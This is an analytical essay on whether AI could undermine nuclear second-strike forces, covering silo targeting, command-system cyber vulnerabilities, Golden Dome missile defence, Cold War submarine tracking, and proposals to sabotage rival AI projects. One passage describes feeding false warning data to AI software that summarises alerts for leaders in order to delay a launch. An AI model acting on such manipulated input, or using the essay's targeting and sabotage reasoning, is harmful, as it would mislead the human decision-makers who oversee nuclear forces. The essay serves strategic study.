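The American military assumes that the silos of Russia's SS-18 and Topol missiles can withstand at least 10,000 psi, but Kristensen and his co-authors think the real figure for almost all hardened targets is 2,000 psi. With the newer fuze, an attacker's chance of destroying all 136 silos would be about 7 per cent if they could withstand 10,000 psi and 99 per cent if they could withstand only 2,000. Even at the lower figure, one or two silos would survive on average if one warhead in ten failed to arrive.

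American planners once had similar worries about their own silos. Bunn and Tsipis recount that Soviet tests of a much more accurate guidance system in 1977 raised fears of a "window of vulnerability", in which a first strike could destroy most American land-based missiles. Bunn and Tsipis objected that simple calculations leave out the large uncertainties of a real attack. According to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), the alarm nevertheless opened the way for new American weapons, including the Trident II, whose accuracy now threatens Russia's silos.

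Silos can also use up an attacker's arsenal. War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* describes simulated Russian strikes on America's 400 silo missiles, which carry one warhead each. Firing one warhead at every silo left about 205 missiles intact. Firing every warhead on Russia's ballistic missiles, three or four per silo, still left about 102. Russia would have used nearly 1,400 warheads to destroy about 300, and the United States would still have about 1,000 warheads on submarines.

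### Empty silos

Even an accurate strike on a silo is useless if the missile has already been launched. In 2017, Kristensen and his co-authors estimated that the United States would have about 30 minutes' warning of an attack and Russia 15 or less, because Russia then had no working early-warning satellites and its ground radars could not detect missiles beyond the horizon. Pimpale thinks leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess an attack and order a reply, which is longer than missiles from submarines near the coast would take to arrive.

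An attacker relying on that gap has to hit all the silos at almost the same moment. Once the first warhead exploded, the victim's leaders would know the alarm was real and could launch any missile that still had a few minutes before its silo was hit. But if China's silo missiles don't have their warheads fitted, they cannot launch on warning, and their only protection is the hardness and number of the silos.

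Modern AI has contributed little to the accuracy that threatens silos. Most of the improvement came from better guidance, better navigation and a new fuze, although Kristensen and his co-authors quote a description of the fuze's 1980s predecessor as "an early and sophisticated use of artificial intelligence in a weapon". The chance of destroying a silo is already around 90 per cent, so AI can add little except to make smaller warheads sufficient. The United States also had more than enough accurate warheads for Russia's 136 silos in 2017. Using two against each silo would have taken 54 per cent of the 506 warheads with the new fuze then on its submarines.

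### Getting an order through

*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a report for the Federation of American Scientists, lists five jobs for the American nuclear command system: detecting and assessing an attack, adapting war plans, connecting the president with advisers, carrying the president's orders to the forces, and managing those forces afterwards. The system must also meet two competing demands, that the weapons always work when the president orders their use and that they never work without that order.

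For a state to retaliate after an attack, somebody with authority to give the order must be alive and know what has happened. At least one communication channel must reach a crew whose weapon has survived, and the crew must be able to confirm that the order is genuine. Governments provide several ways to do each of these things. If an attacker had a 90 per cent chance of cutting each of four independent channels, it would have a 66 per cent chance of cutting all four. Channels that share software or a satellite are less independent, because one flaw could disable several of them.

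Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* argues that accurate weapons and better sensors have made command systems especially vulnerable. However, Kristensen and his co-authors think that Russia has very few major leadership posts with rooms perhaps 800 feet underground, and that American planners would keep their most powerful warheads for these.

How much disruption an attacker needs depends on which weapons it wants to stop. To catch missiles in their silos, it only has to confuse the warning system or delay a launch decision by ten or fifteen minutes. A short delay would not stop a submarine from retaliating, because its crew can wait weeks for communications to be restored. Crews may also have instructions in case no order ever comes, like the letters aboard British submarines. A cyberattack is therefore much better suited to helping a strike on silos than to preventing retaliation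 from the sea. Even against silos it might backfire, since a government whose warning satellites and radars all failed together could well conclude that an attack had begun.

### What AI hacking does and does not imply

Hays writes that many American components were built around analogue technology and that the Pentagon is only now replacing them with digital systems. He expects the new systems to be faster and more resilient but to have new cyber and supply-chain weaknesses, and he worries that too many organisations share responsibility for the work. An attacker with capable AI would have more software to search for flaws than it would have had twenty years ago.

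The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the companies that build advanced models test how well the models can attack computer systems. Models have improved quickly at this, but the tests mostly measure whether a model can find and exploit flaws in a network it can already reach. Isolated military networks are designed to be out of reach, so an attacker would need an insider, a careless technician or a component tampered with before delivery. A better model could make the malicious software easier to write, but the attacker would still need one of these ways to get it into the network.

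Isolation also makes it hard to know whether an attack will work. An attacker outside the network may be unable to signal its software to start or check that the software has survived an update. The attacker could rehearse on a copy of the system if it knew enough to build one. Failure would matter far more than in espionage, because a leader who relied on a cyberattack to keep Russia's missiles in their silos could lose cities if it failed.

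The tests are better evidence of danger at the edges of a nuclear command system, where it depends on suppliers, commercial communications and the electricity grid. They also measure a skill that defenders can use. A military can run the same models on its own code, which the attacker does not have, and find many of the flaws first. It may not fix them in time, because these systems change slowly.

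AI inside the command system would be another target. In 2025, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said the command would use AI to speed up human decisions, with a person involved in every action critical to using nuclear weapons. Congress had already adopted a policy statement that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. If software summarised warning data for the president's advisers, an enemy could delay a launch by feeding the software false information, without touching the launch system.

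### Why survivors are easier to stop

A missile defence has three chances to stop an ICBM. Frederick Lamb, a physicist at the University of Illinois, sets out their timing in *The Golden Dome Proposal* (2026).

| Phase | How long it lasts | What the interceptor must hit | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost | 2–5 minutes | The rising missile, before it releases its warhead | The interceptor must already be close |
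| Midcourse | 20–30 minutes | A warhead coasting through space | Decoys follow the same path |
| Terminal | About 30 seconds | A warhead falling through the atmosphere | Very little time, so each site protects a small area |

A state that struck first would choose the moment, so its defences would be ready, and it would face far fewer warheads. Russia has about 1,600 warheads deployed on missiles, about 1,260 of them on mobile launchers and submarines. If a strike destroyed every silo and 95 per cent of the warheads on mobile launchers and submarines, 63 warheads would survive. Pimpale gives interceptors in today's American system a 55 per cent chance of a hit. At that rate, firing eight at each surviving warhead would take about 500 interceptors and give roughly a 90 per cent chance of stopping them all. Firing eight at each warhead in the intact force would take almost 13,000 interceptors.

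A system that meets the aims of America's Golden Dome programme could engage a North Korean attack but would be "overwhelmed" by one from a major power, according to Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026). That is a fair judgement about defending against a first strike, but it may not apply to retaliation, because after losing most of its weapons Russia might be able to launch little more than North Korea could.

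### Golden Dome in 2026

Golden Dome began with a January 2025 executive order calling for a defence against missile attacks by any adversary, including Russia and China. In September 2026 its director, General Michael Guetlein, described narrower priorities. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), he named defence against attacks by rogue states and against "coercive decapitation", meaning a surprise strike on US leaders. The first stage, due in 2028, would connect existing sensors and weapons. The second, due in 2035, would add new technologies such as directed-energy weapons.

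Missile defence against a decapitation strike would, if it worked, make American retaliation more reliable. Interceptors could also shield a state that has struck first from retaliation, and Russia and China could not easily tell which purpose a given interceptor served.

The cost estimates differ enormously. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026) traces how they moved.

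| Date | Whose estimate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| By May 2025 | Congressional Budget Office (CBO) | $524 billion |
| May 2025 | President Trump | $175 billion, finished in three years |
| March 2026 | Guetlein | $185 billion over ten years |
| May 2026 | CBO | $1.2 trillion over 20 years |

The two latest figures are for different systems. CBO priced a defence that would meet the executive order's requirements, because the Pentagon had not published its design and refused requests for briefings. Guetlein says outsiders have misunderstood what he is building. In November 2026, Senate appropriators called for an independent estimate and criticised the programme's reliance on one-off funding, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). By then, Congress had provided nearly $25 billion.

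The Pentagon has released few details of its missile defence tests. Guetlein's deputy, Marcia Holmes, said that the command software had passed several tests "with flying colors". In June, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that a directed-energy weapon had autonomously detected and destroyed drones and cruise missiles, according to OKDIARIO's *The U.S. just ran the first test of its Golden Dome shield*. Those targets are much slower than a nuclear warhead.

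By August 2026, twelve contractors had passed ground tests for space-based interceptors. The Straits Times' *Pentagon sets funds and dates for secret Golden Dome space programme* reports that flight tests are planned to begin in 2027 and the first attempt to destroy a missile in 2029. Purchases could follow from 2030. Guetlein has told Congress that the cost may keep space interceptors out of the final design.

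### Ten missiles at a time

Space-based interceptors account for about 70 per cent of the purchase cost in CBO's estimate, or more than $700 billion. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that CBO assumed a constellation of about 7,800 interceptors, able to engage up to ten ICBMs at once. The satellites would have to orbit so low that atmospheric drag would bring them down within about five years, so the United States would need to buy about 31,000 over two decades.

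That is roughly $23 million per satellite, and $70 billion for each additional missile the system could engage at once. An enemy could offset that $70 billion by building one more missile, for far less money, and launching it with the others. The cost-exchange ratio matters before a war, while the enemy can still build. After a successful first strike, the enemy can no longer add missiles, but it will have chosen the size of its arsenal with that in mind. A single surviving Chinese SSBN, with about 12 missiles, could launch more than CBO's constellation is designed to handle.

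Analysts say that interceptors, not launch, drive the cost of Golden Dome, so cheaper rockets would not solve the cost problem (Albon, 2025). This makes Golden Dome a better target for AI-assisted engineering than a project whose main cost is launch. If AI cut costs tenfold, as Pimpale forecasts, countering each additional missile would cost about $7 billion, still more than the missile itself would cost. But a government set on escaping retaliation might pay it, and the United States could easily afford the whole layer at about $70 billion over 20 years. Tom Karako, a missile-defence expert at CSIS, cautions that CBO had to assume the number and types of interceptors.

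Software could help more directly by shortening the time between detecting a launch and firing at it. Suppose a missile burns for three minutes and the defence needs one minute to respond, leaving two minutes for an interceptor to reach it. If AI cut the response to half a minute, each interceptor could travel about 25 per cent further, and the constellation could be roughly a third smaller. But an enemy that built missiles with a two-minute burn would cut the interceptor's travel time from two minutes to one, and the defence would need about four times as many satellites. (These figures ignore the time an interceptor takes to accelerate.)

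*Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) concludes that space interceptors would be expensive and brittle, and that Russia and China could easily counter them.

### Decoys

In space there is no air to slow a light object more than a heavy one, so a balloon and a warhead released together follow the same path for 20 minutes or more. An enemy can also hide the warhead inside one of the balloons. If each of the 63 Russian survivors released ten decoys that the defence could not rule out, the defence would need about 5,500 interceptors instead of 500. Firing fewer at each object would save interceptors but let more warheads through.

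The current American system, based in Alaska and California, intercepts warheads in the midcourse phase. An American Physical Society panel concluded in its 2025 report, *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense*, that the system could not be expected within 15 years to handle more than the simplest attacks, by a few unsophisticated missiles, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome*. An earlier study by the society found that the Pentagon had tested the system far less often than is usual for a deployed weapon, with uneven results and decoys that were not realistic enough, the American Institute of Physics reported.

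AI could compare tiny differences in temperature, brightness and wobble across several sensors to tell the warhead from decoys. But, as with mobile launchers, the enemy would control many of the examples the AI learned from, and might save its best decoys for a war. Destroying missiles in the boost phase avoids this problem because the decoys are still on board. Boese reported that the Pentagon was already proposing this in 2003, and that physicists were questioning whether it would work.

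### The requirement nearest to being met

Destroying silos is the closest of the six requirements to being met, mostly without modern AI. An American strike on Russia's silos would probably leave only a few intact if Russia did not launch first. But silos hold only about a fifth of the warheads on Russia's missiles. They hold at most 221 of the 601 warheads on China's missiles, although that share is growing as China fills its new silo fields.

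Attacks on China's mobile launchers and silos would also draw on the same supply of warheads. Attacking the launchers, even if each stayed on one road, would use about 920 of the roughly 1,370 warheads on American missiles, and aiming two at each of China's 350 new silos would take another 700. The United States could load more warheads from storage, but other governments might notice. If it gave the launchers priority, it would have enough left for only one warhead per silo. If each warhead had a 90 per cent chance of destroying its silo, about 35 silos would survive. If the missiles in them were armed, current American missile defence could engage only 11 of their warheads.

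## How states respond when their nuclear forces look vulnerable

For much of the Cold War, the United States could find some of the weapons the Soviet Union was trying to hide. It followed Soviet SSBNs on patrol, and in the 1980s it set up a programme to track missile trucks. Moscow learned of at least some of this, and its reactions are the closest precedent for what Russia or China might do if AI threatened their ability to retaliate.

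### What the United States could find

In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), the political scientists Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green reconstructed the American effort to locate Soviet nuclear forces from declassified documents, official histories and officers' recollections. They argue that outside experts repeatedly underestimated it. American intelligence interviewed more than 300,000 people who had returned from the Soviet Union after the Second World War, including prisoners and German scientists, and used their accounts to map military sites. Yet most analysts at RAND in the 1950s assumed that the United States did not know where Soviet air bases were. Spy planes and, from 1960, satellites added the missing information.

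Experts then said that submarines and mobile missiles were different because they moved. Early Soviet SSBNs carried short-range missiles, so they had to sail from northwestern Russia into the Atlantic to threaten American cities. That took them through the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, which the United States monitored with SOSUS, a network of listening arrays on the seabed. SOSUS used a deep layer of the ocean where sound travels most slowly. Sound that leaves this layer bends back towards it, so it can travel hundreds of miles with little loss. The network narrowed a submarine's position to an area that aircraft and attack submarines could search. An attack submarine then followed the SSBN, sometimes for its whole patrol. If it lost contact, SOSUS and the aircraft could often find the SSBN again.

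The Los Angeles Times' *Change in Soviets' Sub Tactics Tied to Spy Case* (1985) reported that US submarines trailing Soviet missile submarines were often within 200 yards of them, and that Navy officials thought they could hear a missile hatch open and might sink the boat before it fired. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, later recalled that the Navy knew Soviet submarines by hull number and had attack submarines trailing those at sea. He believed the Navy could have done "something quite serious" to the Soviet ballistic missile submarine force at short notice. This is strong testimony, but it does not establish that the Navy could have destroyed every boat.

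Mobile launchers were harder to target. In July 1985, the year the Soviet Union deployed its truck-mounted SS-25 missile, a US presidential directive ordered an urgent programme to attack them. According to an official history of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, the programme had to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of the force. Even at the upper figure, a quarter of the launchers would have survived, so the goal was to limit damage rather than carry out a disarming strike. A quarter of Russia's present 198 launchers would be about 50.

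Much of the effort relied on intercepting radio signals. A Soviet launcher travelled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker, a supply vehicle and guards, whose crews had reason to radio one another and headquarters. Satellites could place a transmitter within an area several kilometres across. Codebreakers might do better, because when a convoy reported reaching a numbered site, analysts who had worked out where that site was knew the convoy's exact position. The United States also began building a stealthy drone to loiter over Soviet territory and watch the launchers continuously, but cancelled it when the Cold War ended. To shorten the time between finding a launcher and striking it, the Air Force studied how to give its ICBMs new targets faster, and a 1988 analysis found that crews could retarget ten missiles in just under 12 minutes.

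How well this worked is mostly secret. The NSA history has two pages on the agency's contribution, all blacked out by censors. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praised the research but predicted that sceptics would object to how often Long and Green use words such as "likely", "suggestive" and "could have". That objection is stronger for the mobile missiles than for the submarines. Collisions, admirals' accounts and Soviet behaviour all support the claim that the Navy could trail SSBNs, whereas the claim about mobile missiles rests largely on what the United States spent and what its technology ought to have been able to do.

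Long and Green also dispute the usual lesson of the 1991 Scud hunt. The United States had done almost nothing to map Iraq's launch sites beforehand, and Iraqi crews stayed off the radio. A government is less likely to keep nuclear crews off the radio, because crews cut off from headquarters would be slow to fire and hard to supervise. An attacker could therefore spend years of peacetime learning a nuclear force's habits. AI would be well suited to that work, which consists of finding patterns in large archives of signals and images.

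### How Moscow learned, and what it did

In 1970 alone, American submarines collided at least three times with Soviet submarines they were following, which gave the Soviet navy direct evidence of the tracking. The Soviet Union also bought secret naval communications from John Walker, an American naval officer, for more than 15 years until his arrest in 1985. According to *Navy Says Fleet Code Breached*, a press report on the case, Admiral James Watkins, the head of the Navy, said that the material gave the Soviets a better understanding of American submarine operations and had "perhaps" helped them close the technological gap.

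The Soviet Union made its submarines quieter and kept its missile submarines closer to home. Soviet designers turned to quieting in about 1975, after 20 years of emphasising speed, the Los Angeles Times reported. Delta-class ballistic missile submarines, which entered service in the 1970s, could hit the United States from waters near the Soviet coast, known as bastions, so they no longer had to pass the American listening network. The water there was also too shallow for sound to travel hundreds of miles. An interviewee in the *1980s Maritime Strategy Series*, published by the American naval think tank CIMSEC, said the Soviets planned to make the Barents Sea a bastion because they knew exactly what the US Navy intended to do.

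Walker's information cannot explain all of this. A new missile takes many years to develop, so work on the Delta's weapons probably began before he could have influenced it. Longer range was also useful regardless of what Walker revealed. The espionage may have sped up decisions that Soviet planners would have reached anyway.

The United States adapted. Its submarines waited outside Soviet ports and picked up Deltas as they left. It built ships that towed very long, sensitive sonar arrays, and temporary seabed sensors that it could lay near the bastions at short notice. The American advantage still shrank. *The Third Battle*, Cote's history of Cold War submarine hunting, dates the Navy's "happy time" to 1960–1980 and acoustic parity to 1980–1990. The advantage lasted about two decades, long enough for the Soviet Union to respond. Most AI scenarios assume a lead of only a few years.

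The Soviet Union deployed SS-25 missiles on trucks and SS-24 missiles on trains. It also prepared for the loss of its leaders with the Perimeter system, which entered service in about 1985. By most accounts, Perimeter was designed to detect a nuclear attack and then contact the General Staff. If nobody answered, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the launch order. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, notes that experts disagree about how the system worked and whether it was ever fully deployed.

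Perimeter appeals to a government that fears decapitation because leaders who trust that retaliation will follow their deaths can wait when a warning is ambiguous. Soviet leaders had some reason to fear for their communications. According to one source that Long and Green cite, American intelligence had found a way to stop the Soviet high command from sending orders to its missiles, submarines and aircraft, although the Soviets later fixed the flaw. No public evidence connects that discovery to Perimeter.

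Fear of a first strike also led the KGB to run a programme named "Nuclear Missile Attack" to watch for signs that the West was preparing one. In November 1983, when NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, Soviet forces suspended most flights and went to round-the-clock readiness. National Security Archive (2018), a research group that publishes declassified documents, found no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent, but concluded that the confrontation had raised the risk of war by miscalculation. The submarine hunt was one cause of the confrontation, along with hostile speeches on both sides and new American missiles in Europe that could reach Soviet territory in minutes.

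Two months before Able Archer, a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be a malfunction and told his superiors so.

*The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* recounts how a false alarm over American silos in the 1970s led to a massive US build-up. States therefore respond to the vulnerability they perceive, so a convincing rumour about AI could set off some of the same reactions as a working sensor.

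### Whether the advantage paid

American leaders sometimes acted as if better intelligence gave them an edge. President Eisenhower was willing to suspend spy flights and negotiate over Berlin because he thought the United States could already destroy the Soviet Union without more targeting information. President Kennedy had officials draft a first-strike plan after satellites showed that the Soviets had almost no operational missile force. Neither president attacked, though intelligence affected the confidence of both. But these episodes took place before the Navy could reliably trail SSBNs and before the Soviet arsenal became very large.

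For the later period, the best evidence is about what leaders believed. H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXIII-11* discusses Green's book *The Revolution that Failed*, which asks why the superpowers kept competing in the 1970s if mutual vulnerability had made competition pointless. Green argues that American officials thought a nuclear advantage would help them in crises and reassure their allies. In a 2017 article, *The MAD Who Wasn't There*, he and Long argued that Soviet leaders also doubted that their second strike would stay secure. If so, the American effort affected Soviet leaders, but it does not follow that they made concessions because of it.

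*Negotiating Primacy* (2025) makes the clearest claim of a political gain. It argues that the United States used the idea of strategic stability to tip the balance in its favour during negotiations over START, the 1991 treaty that cut both sides' long-range nuclear forces. The treaty reflected Washington's idea of stability rather than a compromise with Moscow's. But the Soviet Union was collapsing when it signed, and its economic weakness and political upheaval would probably have produced a treaty on American terms even if the US Navy had never followed a Soviet submarine.

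Secrecy made the advantage harder to use. In *Conceal or Reveal* (*International Security*), Green and Long found that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability when they could duplicate it by other means and when they doubt that the rival can counter it. The US Navy's public strategy of the 1980s, which threatened Soviet SSBNs in their bastions, seems to fit. The Navy had several ways to find submarines, and the Soviets could not quickly replace a noisy fleet. An AI program that recognised a launcher's habits would be a poor choice to reveal, because crews could change them within weeks.

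The dispute over whether nuclear superiority helps states coerce one another has the same problem, because researchers who compare warhead totals don't account for each state's ability to find the other's weapons.

### China's silos and warheads

In 2021, analysts using satellite images discovered that China was building missile silos on a large scale. According to Liang (2026) in the Arms Control Association's magazine, the US Department of Defense reported in December 2025 that China had put DF-31 missiles in about 100 of the silos in its new fields. China's stockpile remained in the low 600s of warheads, and it was producing them more slowly than in earlier years, but American intelligence still thought it might have 1,000 operational warheads by 2030. That would require about 400 more in five years.

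China's empty silos also offer some protection, and they cost far less than silos with missiles in them. If 250 of its 350 new silos are empty and an attacker cannot tell which, aiming two warheads at every new silo would waste 500 warheads, more than a third of those now on American missiles.

The Pentagon says China is making progress towards launch on warning, which China calls "early warning counterstrike". In December 2024, China launched several ICBMs in quick succession, which suggests it could fire multiple silo missiles before an attack arrived. The test demonstrated rapid launch but not the warning system or decision-making procedures.

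Beijing gave its own explanation in a white paper on arms control on November 27, 2025. It said China keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum level national security requires, will not use nuclear weapons first and will never join an arms race. It accused the United States of strengthening its ability to fight a nuclear war and of deliberately blurring the line between missile defence and attack. In response, it said, China was improving its early warning, command and control, rapid response, the ability of its missiles to penetrate defences, and the survivability of its forces. Beijing did not acknowledge the new silos in the paper or say how many warheads a minimum force needs.

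Taken at face value, the white paper describes a state protecting its second strike. Henrik Hiim, Taylor Fravel and Magnus Langset Trøan reached a broadly similar view in *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma*, a 2023 article in *International Security* based on Chinese writings and interviews with Chinese experts. They found that Chinese strategists worry that the United States has become more willing to use nuclear weapons first in a limited way, for instance in a war over Taiwan, and that American conventional weapons and missile defences endanger China's ability to retaliate. On this account, each side's conventional and nuclear preparations alarm the other, even if both sides mean them defensively.

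Other analysts think China plans to use its nuclear weapons for coercion. In the National Institute for Public Policy's *Journal of Policy & Strategy* (2026), Creedon, Edelman and colleagues, former officials from both American parties, argue that Beijing believes its shorter-range nuclear missiles give it an advantage over the United States and its Asian allies. The Pentagon alleges that China wants low-yield warheads to deter even non-nuclear military action. Warheads for limited use against military targets do little to protect China's ability to retaliate, so if the allegation is right, survivability cannot be China's only aim.

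Long and Green predicted in 2015 that if China behaved like earlier rising powers, it would not accept decisive nuclear inferiority forever. This suggests that China would have built more weapons as it became richer, whatever the United States did.

Fear of a disarming strike and ambition overlap as explanations for China's build-up, since a secure second strike would also allow China to take risks over Taiwan. If fear drives the build-up, American progress in using AI to find launchers would speed it up, and credible limits might slow it down. Neither would make much difference if the motive is ambition. The silos and warning systems fit both explanations. The slower production of warheads is evidence against a rapid race to parity, but one year's figures may reflect problems in the factories.

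### Russia's answer to missile defence

The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited American and Russian missile defences, after President George W. Bush announced its withdrawal in December 2001. On March 1, 2018, President Putin unveiled a set of new weapons and presented them as Russia's response to the withdrawal. *Red Glare* (Long, 2018) quotes one reaction that called them "Dr. Strangelove weapons". Each avoids missile defences in a different way. The Avangard glider manoeuvres on its way to the target, the Burevestnik cruise missile has a nuclear engine that would let it fly very long distances at low altitude, and the Sarmat ICBM can carry many warheads and decoys. Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, stays underwater, out of reach of missile interceptors.

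Russia can already overwhelm today's small American missile defence without these weapons. They make more sense as insurance against a future in which the United States destroys most Russian missiles first and uses a much larger defence against the rest. Putin may also have wanted prestige, and the defence industry had an interest in keeping its engineers employed.

Outsiders have doubted whether Poseidon exists in usable form, although Putin announced a successful test in October 2025. The torpedo could also make a crisis more dangerous, because a government cannot easily stay in contact with it on a long underwater voyage. A threatened state can take a long time to develop new ways to deliver a warhead. Russia put its first Avangard gliders on duty in December 2019, 18 years after Bush's announcement.

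The United States has since given Russia and China more reason to worry. According to Liang, the defence policy act that President Trump signed in December 2025 removed language meant to reassure them that the United States would rely on nuclear deterrence, not interceptors, against their larger missile forces.

### What a state might do if AI seemed about to disarm it

Long and Green expected states that feared American intelligence to disperse their forces, raise their readiness or delegate the authority to launch. Writers on superintelligence add that states might attack the AI itself. The table ranks the main responses from least to most dangerous. This ranking is a judgement based on the Cold War record and the arguments below, since no state has yet faced this situation.

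| Response | How soon it could take effect | Cost to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Limits agreed by treaty | Years | Little money, but intrusive inspections |
| Larger arsenals | Months to add stored warheads; five years or more for new silos | Very high for new missiles |
| Cyberattacks on AI projects | Weeks to months | Low |
| Jamming or attacking satellites | Minutes to hours | Low for jamming, higher for destroying many satellites |
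| Hair-trigger alert | Hours with a working warning system; years without one | Moderate |
| Automated launch | Years | Moderate |
| Missile strikes on AI projects | Hours | Little money, but probably a war |
| Preventive nuclear war | Hours | The loss of many of its own cities |

The cheapest steps are to make submarines quieter and keep them where they are hard to reach, as Moscow set out to do. Crews can also hide launchers under netting and keep more of them on the road. The table omits these measures because they threaten nobody in peacetime, though sending out every launcher during a crisis may look like preparation for an attack.

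A state can respond by building a larger arsenal, which works well against small improvements in an attacker's accuracy but badly against large ones. If AI raised an attacker's chance of destroying each mobile ICBM launcher from 90 to 95 per cent, China would need 264 launchers instead of 132 for an average of 13 to survive. At 99 per cent it would need about 1,300, and it would probably look for another solution well before building that many.

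A state with warheads in storage can act much faster. Creedon, Edelman and colleagues recommend that the United States add reserve warheads to its deployed missiles to deter Russia and China at the same time, and say it could do so fairly quickly and at modest cost. More deployed American warheads would also make a barrage against Chinese launchers more feasible, so Beijing might respond by building more. Ross expects such a race between major powers, but thinks American superiority would discourage some weaker states from competing.

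A state can protect its silo missiles without building new ones by keeping them on hair-trigger alert, ready to launch on warning of an attack. A false warning could then start a war. Suppose a state has one serious false alarm every ten years, and its leaders would mistake one in a hundred such alarms for a real attack. The chance that it launches by mistake within 30 years is about 3 per cent. If less time to decide raised the error rate to one in twenty, the chance would be about 14 per cent. A rival that sees preparations for launch may also raise its own alert.

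**Automated launch.** States with less confidence in their second strike are more likely to take dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear systems, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. The Soviet case fits this pattern, although Perimeter used ordinary automation. Modern AI would add two problems. Engineers would have to train a warning program on simulations, because no large set of real nuclear attacks exists. Operators who trust a machine too much also stop checking it, so an officer in Petrov's position might accept a false alarm as real.

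The article gives good reasons for doubting that governments would go that far. Leaders dislike giving up control over escalation, and armed forces test their systems heavily because they want them to work. The United States has also promised to keep a human involved in any decision to use nuclear weapons. These reasons apply least to leaders who expect to be killed before they can decide. Such leaders might also want others to believe their threat. In Schwartz and Horowitz's survey, automation made British respondents somewhat more likely to believe or yield to a Russian nuclear threat.

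A state can hide its mobile launchers by jamming satellites instead of destroying them, but the satellites' owner might not know whether the jamming was meant to protect launchers or to conceal an attack. If the same satellites also provided missile warning or communications for nuclear forces, the owner's leaders would have reason to assume an attack was coming. Jamming would help the launchers most in the early hours of a crisis, which is also when it would be easiest to misread.

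### Sabotaging the AI instead

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed that great powers would attack a rival's AI projects before those projects could produce a decisive weapon. They call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. They claim that great powers are already in this situation, and that governments should make it more stable because it would discourage anyone from racing to superintelligence alone.

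Oscar Delaney of IAPS restated the argument as three claims, using the case in which the United States leads in AI. He gave each a probability, assuming that the ones before it hold:

1. China expects that American superintelligence would leave it nearly powerless (70 per cent).
2. China therefore takes action that delays American AI development by at least six months (60 per cent).
3. The United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60 per cent).

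Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 per cent, which Delaney describes as the chance that these dynamics slow AI development by at least six months. But his second claim already includes that delay, so by his own numbers the chance of a delay is 42 per cent. The 25 per cent figure is better read as the chance that China causes a delay and the United States then gives up the race. Both figures are rough. If each of the three probabilities were ten points lower, their product would be 15 per cent, and if each were ten points higher, it would be 39 per cent.

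A state could launch cyberattacks on training runs, secretly sabotage power lines, assassinate researchers or fire conventional missiles at data centres. At the extreme, it could set off nuclear explosions at high altitude that would wreck electronics across the United States. Delaney expects a state to escalate gradually. Each step would show the other side how seriously its rival took the matter and leave time to negotiate.

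Critics at RAND, IAPS and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have responded to the proposal, and Delaney collects the strongest objections. One is that nuclear deterrence has a fairly clear trigger, a nuclear attack, while AI projects grow by small steps, so no single training run obviously justifies sabotage. Supporters answer that an unclear line can still deter, as with Russian aircraft that approach NATO airspace. But one side can also cross an unclear line more easily without realising.

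Another objection is that sabotage may fail, because the United States could spread training across many sites or move data centres underground. That would take years and a great deal of money, and for now the most advanced computing is concentrated in places that an attacker can find. China might also prefer to copy or steal American models, since a state that expects to catch up soon has less need to attack. Russia has almost no AI industry, so it may have more reason than China to try sabotage.

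The doctrine also depends on the survival of the nuclear forces it is meant to protect. A state can risk bombing a data centre in Virginia only if it expects fear of nuclear retaliation to restrain the American response. If AI had exposed the state's submarines and launchers, it would have lost that protection, so it would have to act early, when the danger was still speculative and its own officials were least likely to agree that it was real. But a state that trusted its second strike would have less reason to attack at all. Delaney himself lists the resilience of nuclear weapons as a reason to doubt the first claim.

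### Preventive war

A state starts a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later, but Long and Green worry most about a conflict that has already begun. If the United States were winning a conventional war decisively and seemed able to find its enemy's nuclear weapons, the enemy might use some of them first to force a halt to the war. American leaders who saw the enemy's launchers dispersing might feel that they were losing their chance to strike.

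An attack without a preceding crisis is much less likely. China or Russia would have to start a nuclear war to prevent the loss of its deterrent, while the United States still had hundreds of warheads hidden at sea. States have generally made preventive attacks on opponents that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before the first Chinese test in 1964 but decided against it.

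A weak state may instead become more cautious. Long and Green suggest that an outgunned nuclear power might draw back politically to avoid a competition it could not afford, and that Iran might conclude that a survivable arsenal was not worth the trouble. North Korea has shown little sign of such caution, judging by its new solid-fuel missiles.

### Agreeing on limits

In the ABM Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences, which threatened each side's ability to retaliate. The limits lasted about 30 years, and both sides could check compliance because satellites can detect large radars and interceptor sites. Interceptors in orbit could also be counted, but software that finds submarines in sonar recordings could not. Radar satellites that can track missile launchers would be hard to restrict because they can also track tanks. Treaties could therefore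 probably limit an attacker's missile defences more easily than its ability to find weapons.

Governments have little enthusiasm for such treaties. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. The Pentagon says China has "no appetite" for arms control, and China maintains that the two largest nuclear powers must reduce their arsenals first. China has proposed that the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty promise not to use nuclear weapons first against one another. Such a promise would be easy to make but impossible to verify.

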